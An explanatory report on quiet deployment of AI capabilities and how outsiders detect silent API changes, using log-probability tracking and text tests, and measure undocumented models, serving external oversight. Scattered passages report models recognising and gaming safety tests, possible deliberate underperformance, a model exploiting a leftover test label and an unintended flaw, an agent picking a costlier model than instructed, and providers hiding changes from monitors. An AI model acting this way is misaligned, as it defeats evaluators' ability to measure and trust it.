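# Whether quiet deployment of AI capabilities helps or harms outside oversight

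## What quiet deployment is and who watches from outside

Quiet deployment means putting an AI capability into real use without announcing it, documenting it or reporting it to a regulator, or while doing only some of these things. For example, AI companies swap the model behind an existing service, sell a stronger setting under an existing safety report, supply a model to another firm to sell under its own brand, or keep their newest model for their own staff. Outside oversight is scrutiny by people the developer neither employs nor directs, chiefly regulators, independent researchers, journalists and users. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether quiet deployment makes it harder for these outsiders to find a dangerous capability in time.

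One worry about quiet deployment is that outsiders can't examine a system they don't know exists. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, says in its 2026 paper *Under the Radar* that an AI company could develop advanced hacking capabilities without the US government knowing. The opposing argument is that publicity also does harm, because rivals hurry when they hear of a breakthrough and would-be attackers learn which tools are worth having.

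Some of the disagreement comes from the word "quiet," since a company could keep a model out of the news and still show it to a government. The institute's three proposals would all have companies open their best models, or information about them, to US government agencies, but none calls for telling the public. Facts about the models that companies use in-house are also scarce. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

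### How people reach a model

A model, in the narrow sense, is a large file of numbers (its weights) that training produces. Users usually interact with a system that combines the model with other parts, such as standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block dangerous requests, and databases for looking things up. These parts strongly influence what the system can do, which is why Stix and colleagues write about AI systems and not just models. A scaffold is software around a model that makes the combination more capable than the model alone. It might give the model a web browser, or ask it the same question many times and pick the best answer.

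Deployment begins when a system starts doing real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when people are still building the system. Deployment is external when the system is available to customers or the public, and internal when only the company that built it uses it.

Much external use passes through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. For example, a travel firm that wants a chatbot can write a program that forwards each customer's question to an AI provider and displays the reply. The program has to name an endpoint, an address on the API that the firm expects to serve one particular model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that researchers also need the model to stay the same so that they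 can repeat their experiments, and that regulators who assess a model only once assume that the API will keep serving it. The travel firm's chatbot is an integration, a model built into another product, and the people who use it may not know which model is answering them.

Developers often publish a system card with a major model, reporting its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, runs to more than 240 pages and draws on the work of outside testers as well as the company's own. A card is useful to outsiders only if it describes the system on sale, which is hard to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models through an API. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering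 a request was the one the company had evaluated.

### The forms, from most to least hidden

Internal deployment leaves the fewest traces. When Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, it revealed that Google had been using one of those algorithms for over a year to help schedule work in its data centers, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That use was harmless, but companies also give their staff new general-purpose models while engineers are still training the models to refuse harmful requests and making them cheaper to run. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best publicly known ones.

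In a restricted release, chosen outside organizations get access before the public does, or instead of it. Anthropic released one 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and gave it to a small number of trusted partners. This release was quiet only in the sense that very few people could try Mythos 5, since Anthropic described both forms in a public system card.

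A company can sell a product to the public without disclosing which model it is built on. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own frontier-level model, meaning one that ranks with the most capable of its time. The launch announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's API traffic through a program on their own machine and reading the model's name in it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. It also reports a Cursor employee's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and that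 Cursor did the rest. Outsiders therefore could not have learned how Composer 2 behaved just by identifying its base model.

A provider can also change the system behind an existing endpoint. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update when the change materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. The provider may have trained the model further or stored its weights at lower precision to save money. It may also have left the weights alone and changed the system prompt, the filters, the tools or the amount of computing used for each answer.

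Some such changes are announced, but users can still miss them. In May 2025 Google said that the endpoint for its March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro "now points to" the May 6 version. Customers puzzled over the switch in a thread on Google's developer forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Google had announced the change in a blog post, but software that requested the March model by its date would get the May one, and people using that software might not read the blog. Chauvin and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. The official explanations were rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

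Sometimes the company advertises a stronger setting and publishes no safety report for it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro together in March 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the Thinking version. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) reported that they could find no public safety tests of Pro, or of GPT-5.2 Pro, released three months earlier. After comments from readers, they corrected part of their account to say that Pro is probably a scaffold that runs the Thinking model several times, rather than a separate model.

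Whether that excuses the missing report depends on what a system card is for. OpenAI had argued that tests of GPT-5's ordinary setting were "strong proxies" for its Pro setting. It still ran separate biology tests on the Pro setting, because the extra computing could raise scores and the model was already near OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had objected to an earlier Pro release, arguing that the term "system card" implies that "the model isn't the only thing that matters."

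Public testing under an alias hides the least, since anyone can use the model and only its origin is hidden. On August 20, 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from many providers. The listing included a warning that an unidentified provider would keep users' prompts and the model's answers, The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reported. A week later, the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

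### Unannounced, undocumented and unreported

These cases differ in who was not informed. A deployment is unannounced if the company does not publicize it, undocumented if the company publishes no safety information about it, and unreported if the company does not notify a regulator. A deployment can be any one of these without being the others.

A government can know what an AI model is capable of before the model is public. The clearest evidence is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

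| Case | Announced to the public? | Safety report published? | Known to a government? | Open to any researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, government bodies tested it | No, chosen partners and testers only |
| Unreleased models that CAISI tested | NIST named none | NIST cited none | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Yes | Not for the Pro setting | No public information | Yes, at a high price |
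| Staff-only models that worry the America First Policy Institute | No | No | No, by the institute's account | No |

The unreleased models in the CAISI row were not necessarily unknown to the public. They may well include Mythos Preview, which was famous by May 2026 although the public could not use it. CAISI's record also does not contradict the institute's complaint, because the agreements let the government evaluate models before they become publicly available, while the institute is concerned with models that a company may use for months, or indefinitely, without planning to release them.

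### Four steps of oversight

Outside oversight requires people outside the company to learn that a capability exists, get access to it, measure it and act on what they find. Regulators, researchers and the public are good at different parts of this.

The public contributes most by helping to discover that a capability exists. Kwon and Casper list the signals of an external release: the product's arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and the attention of competitors. Researchers can sometimes also identify a model that its maker has not named. A day after Ox Alpha appeared, the independent tester Ben Davis was "99% certain" that it came from Zhipu, according to 李 (Li) in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Davis was certain partly because Ox Alpha processed video in the same way as an earlier Zhipu model.

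Internal deployment produces none of these signals. Unlike users and researchers, a regulator with legal powers can demand information, but it must first know whom to ask and about what. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start. The company has never released a model, and the institute believes that the US government has no visibility into its work.

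Access is more unequal. The public gets the finished product with its filters on. Independent researchers mostly get the same product through an API, unless the developer grants them more access, and the contract may limit what they can do with it. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies they reviewed as restricting benchmarking, which means running standard tests to compare models. Cohere's terms forbid it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a company could plausibly stretch to cover benchmarking.

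Governments can obtain much more. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test the models' underlying capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 added a scheme, voluntary for developers, that lets US agencies test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners receive it.

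Specialists do most of the measuring. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, gave an unreleased OpenAI model a set of difficult questions on virology methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. Government evaluators can run comparable tests in classified settings, using material that no university could handle. Ordinary users seldom run controlled tests, but researchers can use their complaints to decide where to look. All of these results apply to the version tested. If the provider then changes the model or its scaffold without saying so, an accurate measurement can become misleading.

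Outsiders can act on a finding in several ways. Researchers publish, and other experts revise their estimates of the danger. Customers can leave, journalists can embarrass a company, and voters can press for a law, but only a government can order a company to stop. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements once a problem in a public product becomes visible.

The US government came close to doing that in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly after learning that users could get around the safeguards. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after the company made progress on the safeguards. According to the America First Policy Institute,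 a reportedly leaked copy of the order named those two models and did not mention successors. Some reports suggest Anthropic finished training a successor in late June and no export controls applied to it.

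## Detecting that a model behind an API has changed

When a provider changes the model behind an API endpoint, it usually keeps the endpoint's name and address the same. To detect the change, an outsider has to compare the endpoint's current outputs with earlier ones.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early comparison of this kind, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's answers also shrank from an average of 638 characters to about 4, because the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step.

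Many readers took an early draft of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that capability and behavior are different. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models. Companies then regularly fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) because doing so is cheap. Fine-tuning can stop a model from displaying an ability it still has.

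Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test: all 500 numbers in the draft were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite." Neither version was doing the arithmetic, so a change in the default guess had looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

The 84.0% and 51.1% come from the final version of the study, in which half the numbers are composite, so the March model did better there than Narayanan and Kapoor's result would suggest. This may be because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to identify. Both sides agree that GPT-4's behavior changed a great deal in three months.

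OpenAI had labeled the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the change between them was not hidden. Detecting a hidden change requires testing the same endpoint repeatedly, which gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Why providers make silent changes

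Most of the reasons a model behind an API changes are mundane. Providers change their software and hardware to make models run faster, and they modify the models themselves to block newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Some may also switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, add that a provider may serve different versions to different users at the same time, for example to test an update on a few of them or to follow one country's rules. They stress that none of this has to involve deceit or negligence.

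Other changes happen without the intent of the company's management. The altered Grok prompts were an example, by the official account. Chauvin and colleagues worry that an insider or a compromised supplier could use the same route to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that serves an attacker. Providers can also be slow to notice their own faults. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

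### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints, so they based it on numbers that some APIs return along with the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero for a certainty and more negative for less likely tokens, so a probability of about 90% gives -0.10 and one of about 9% gives -2.40. Log probabilities show how likely the other tokens were, as well as which token the model picked, which is all that the text of an answer shows.

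An unchanged model returns slightly different log probabilities each time, even when it receives the same prompt. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt for two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around steady averages. To detect a change, an outsider therefore has to compare averages and work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

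The method works as follows:

1. Send the endpoint a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". Ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this several times to get a "before" sample, and do the same later to get an "after" sample of equal size.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, because the missing token cannot have scored higher.
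4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic S.

In symbols, for n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average log probabilities are -0.10 and -2.40 before, and -0.16 and -2.10 after. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.30, so S = (0.06 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.18. The first token's probability fell from about 90% to 85%, and the second's rose from about 9% to 12%.

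A permutation test checks whether 0.18 is larger than the endpoint's normal fluctuation would produce. It pools the replies from both samples, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S, repeating this many times. The resulting values show how large S gets when it makes no difference whether a reply came from before or after. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the observed value. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 reached 0.18, the p-value would be 0.003 and chance would be a poor explanation. If 400 did, the difference would be consistent with ordinary noise.

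A single-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model typically alters all of its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. Longer prompts of about 33 tokens improved accuracy by only around one percentage point.

To measure that accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with two others. One asks the model 100 algebra questions from a standard test, and the other, model equality testing, compares samples of text. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

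| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking's lower price is a more certain advantage than its higher score. It was also far better at detecting small changes, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that barely changes the weights.

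### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

They had no record of the real changes to check these alarms against, so to avoid false alarms they used a much stricter rule than the permutation test. S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The S of 0.18 in the example above would not have raised an alarm, however small its p-value, so the true number of changes could be well above 37.

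The large share of open-weight models partly reflects which endpoints they monitored, since most of the providers were companies that host such models, but alarm rates also differed between providers. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 alarms in a combined 11.3 years of monitoring, or roughly one per endpoint every four years. Those from the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or roughly one per endpoint every year. For finding dangerous capabilities, a change by a host of an open-weight model matters less than a change by the developer of a closed model, because researchers can still download the original open weights and test them.

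Chauvin and colleagues contacted some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes, but this settled little. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Monitoring raised no alarms on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but OpenAI's own labels suggest that the configurations behind its models varied a lot. Some of its replies carry a "system fingerprint," a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, and the number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose name includes a date so that customers can rely on getting the same model, returned 129. Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in that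 version when they monitored it in the second half of 2025.

The two studies cover different months, but their results are easy to reconcile if most new codes reflect routine server changes that barely affect the answers. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the codes mean, and its newer API leaves them out. The codes change too often for an auditor to use them to check whether a model is still the one somebody tested.

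### When only the text is available

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

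Everywhere else, outsiders can test only the text the model returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only tests are weaker than tests on log probabilities, especially when the change is subtle.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares an API's answers with a reference's answers to the same prompts. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The basic version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more often than answers from different sources do, the two sources probably differ. A shuffling procedure like the one for S shows whether the gap could be due to chance.

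In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used a version of this test on 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another model. Each audit cost less than $1, but hourly checks add up to the $146 a year in the table.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares simple features of a model's writing, such as word count or emotional tone, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of measurements have the same overall distribution. The test can catch changes that averages miss, because it also responds to differences in spread and shape. However, it needs thousands of texts. With samples of 11,000 texts, comparing word counts usually detected that an extra 3% came from a different model, but failed completely at 2%.

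Their other experiment is closer to what happened to Grok. They had a Llama model write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt, then 3,000 more after adding a line that described it as the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and instructed it to ignore that description. The individual reviews looked normal, but the test detected a clear shift in their emotional tone. An outsider with enough text can therefore sometimes detect a hidden instruction.

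*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes the cheapest of the text-only methods. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero, so the model should always choose the most likely one. On a border input, tiny fluctuations in the calculation determine which token is chosen, so both turn up when the tester repeats the request. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

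A search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Once it has a border input, the method needs only 15 short requests per check. In laboratory tests it scored 0.9 on the same coin-toss scale, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the new method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method fails on endpoints that hide the start of a model's output, as Amazon's service did with the reasoning of two open OpenAI models.

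### What an alarm proves

An alarm is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the new version is more dangerous. The alarm that matched Together AI's changelog came from a real replacement, but other alarms have had more mundane causes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another text-only monitor. When that monitor flagged a model at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 log-probability alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

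The size of S also doesn't show how dangerous a change is, because S measures how far the probabilities moved on a meaningless prompt. An alarm is more useful as a reason to run slower and more expensive tests of what the model can do. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an auditor who cannot tell whether a system has changed must either repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule or assume that any use may involve an unaudited system. A cheap alarm helps the auditor decide when to repeat the audit.

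Even the follow-up tests can miss a harmful change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether they became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning step by step first. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

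Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass its tests and then behave worse after an unannounced change to this setting. Kaplan recommends testing models both with full reasoning and with it shortened or disabled. The experiment used small models that were deliberately harmed, and it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

A test that finds no change is weaker evidence than one that finds a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to "shadow" APIs, whose operators claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass does not certify honest service because the test covers only the samples it used. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also learn to recognize the test prompts and keep answering those with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, since getting caught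 would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger safeguard, in which special hardware signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration that produced it. Outsiders cannot use this safeguard unless the provider installs and runs the hardware.

All of these methods also monitor endpoints, while most people use finished products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API endpoints that OpenAI offers for studying the website's models. Another AI model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery or going along with a delusion, through the API as on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. ChatGPT-5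 differed less and behaved somewhat worse on the website.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested one of the API endpoints twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. Someone who monitored only the endpoint could therefore raise an alarm about a change that never reached the website, or miss a change made only there. For example, the altered Grok prompts were in the version of Grok on X, so someone monitoring xAI's API might have missed them.

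A product with a built-in model may offer no endpoint to monitor. Outsiders then have to use the product as a customer would, which limits how much they can test. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand. Their whole study, including the API half, collected 1,120 replies, compared with more than 1.7 million for the hourly log-probability checks.

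## Measuring what an undocumented model can do

When a company sells a capability without a safety report, outsiders can still buy access and test it. Parv Mahajan and a co-author, who reported the missing tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, first noticed the problem because of a mistake. During a safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, they meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, chose GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000.

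### The GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro case

In the accidental run, GPT-5.2 Pro scored surprisingly well on the LAB-Bench questions about scientific figures. Without tools, it got around 78%, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. When Mahajan and the co-author looked for an official result to check this against, they found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro, as they recount in *the current sota model was released without safety evals*.

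OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025. The first model that seemed to outperform it was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026. The two authors' median guess was that, for at least two months, the strongest system in the world for some dual-use biology tasks (work that could serve medicine or weapons) had been on sale with no public safety tests. The releases were 56 days apart, so "about two months" is more accurate. The claim that Pro was the strongest is less certain, because the only biology score they gave for it came from questions about reading figures, which is a very different task from making a pathogen.

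The same thing happened with GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. OpenAI published some of its capability scores, and it beat both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks the paper compared. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 83.3% against Gemini's 77.1%. The paper considers it highly unlikely that Pro could contribute to a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also apply to Pro. Its greater concern is that researchers tracking how fast dangerous abilities are growing would use numbers that are too low.

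Readers then pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, and that others had complained about it at the time. OpenAI had said that the o3 system card contained the full safety details for o3-pro because the underlying model was the same. The authors withdrew their statement that nobody had commented on the problem. They also accepted that they should have called Pro the best system, not the best model, since it is probably a scaffold, but they kept their recommendations.

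### Does the same model need a second set of tests?

One reader suggested a rationale for OpenAI's practice. A malicious customer could run the Thinking model several times and select the best answer, as Pro probably does, so OpenAI should release the Thinking model only if it is safe even when used this way. If OpenAI has checked that, separate tests of Pro would add little.

Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

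1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and any customer can run the ordinary model ten times. If the task is to break into a computer, the customer will also know which try worked. But a novice with ten answers to a laboratory problem may not know which is right, and choosing among them is part of what Pro customers pay for. Customers also can't exactly copy Pro's method of choosing, because OpenAI's API hides the model's reasoning. The same reader proposed building an imitation of Pro from GPT-5.4 Thinking and comparing the two, which would show how much of Pro's ability a customer could already get.

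OpenAI's own later figures are the best evidence on this question. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats that results for the ordinary setting are generally "strong proxies" for Pro, but it reports separate Pro results in a few places where the extra computing might matter. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly above it, at 81.67%.

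The other is a biochemistry test, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro raised the score about five times as much as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

Neither result changed OpenAI's safeguards. The company already treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology, and it had decided in advance that only a 30% jump in the biochemistry score would call for further investigation. The ordinary setting was a good enough proxy for that decision, but an outsider who relied on it would have underestimated what Pro customers could do.

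### Getting a model to show its full ability

A test score depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest demonstration. It reports results for one model in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a harmless benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The other scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other.

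OpenAI had criticized the standard scaffold about five weeks before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its point. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it allows a fair comparison between companies. Someone looking for dangerous abilities needs the higher figure, since any API customer can turn those settings on.

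Testers also have to allow enough attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a hacking exercise in which a model has to gain higher privileges on a small simulated network. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, had failed all 16 of its attempts. When OpenAI gave it 30, it succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in 30, a tester who allows 16 attempts will see no successes about 58% of the time, because (29/30)^16 ≈ 0.58.

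Refusals are a bigger obstacle for outsiders. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form and agentic biology tests, so a member of the public who ran them would have learned nothing about its ability. SecureBio could measure it only because OpenAI supplied a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse and which scored 97.5% on one of the tests.

If a model refuses only some of the questions, testers can adjust its score for the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting as 48.44%, or 63.46% after this adjustment. Testers can't correct for a safeguard they don't know about. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a background measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without users being explicitly told. An outsider could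 easily mistake the lower performance for a lack of skill.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had almost never recognized tests, but within a few months did so nearly as often as US models. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Such recognition casts more doubt on tests of how a model chooses to behave than on tests of what it knows, although a model could also deliberately underperform on knowledge tests.

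### Paying for the tests

Some runs cost much more than the $6,000 LAB-Bench run. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of its two scaffolds. Each run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and all twelve cost about $358,000. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results, since the scaffold with the higher scores was also cheaper at every level. An outsider who doesn't know the best settings therefore has to pay for test runs to find them.

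Mahajan and a co-author proposed that an existing organization set up a team of one to three people to run a standard set of tests whenever a company releases a major model without a substantial system card. The team would begin with two biology benchmarks, a benchmark on hacking software that runs on blockchains, and Petri, a tool that probes models for misbehavior. Mahajan and the co-author considered cost the main obstacle but thought funders would be interested.

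### Reading a score without the developer's baselines

A biology score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what experts and earlier models score on the same questions. Developers can afford to collect these scores. OpenAI, for example, recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for one test of laboratory protocols, and 12 for another. OpenAI also leaves some of its questions unpublished, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but stops outsiders from running the same test on a model that OpenAI left out of its results.

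Published results from other companies are only a partial substitute. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards and supporting documents, totalling about 476,000 words. It found that companies often run different tests, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different scaffolds, reasoning settings or subsets of the questions.

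Developers can also check how a model got its score. When OpenAI's staff read transcripts from a protein test, they found that some versions of Astra had used a label left in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. In a hacking benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score there might be inflated. Outside testers can read a model's answers and commands, but usually not its full reasoning, so they are more likely to miss such shortcuts.

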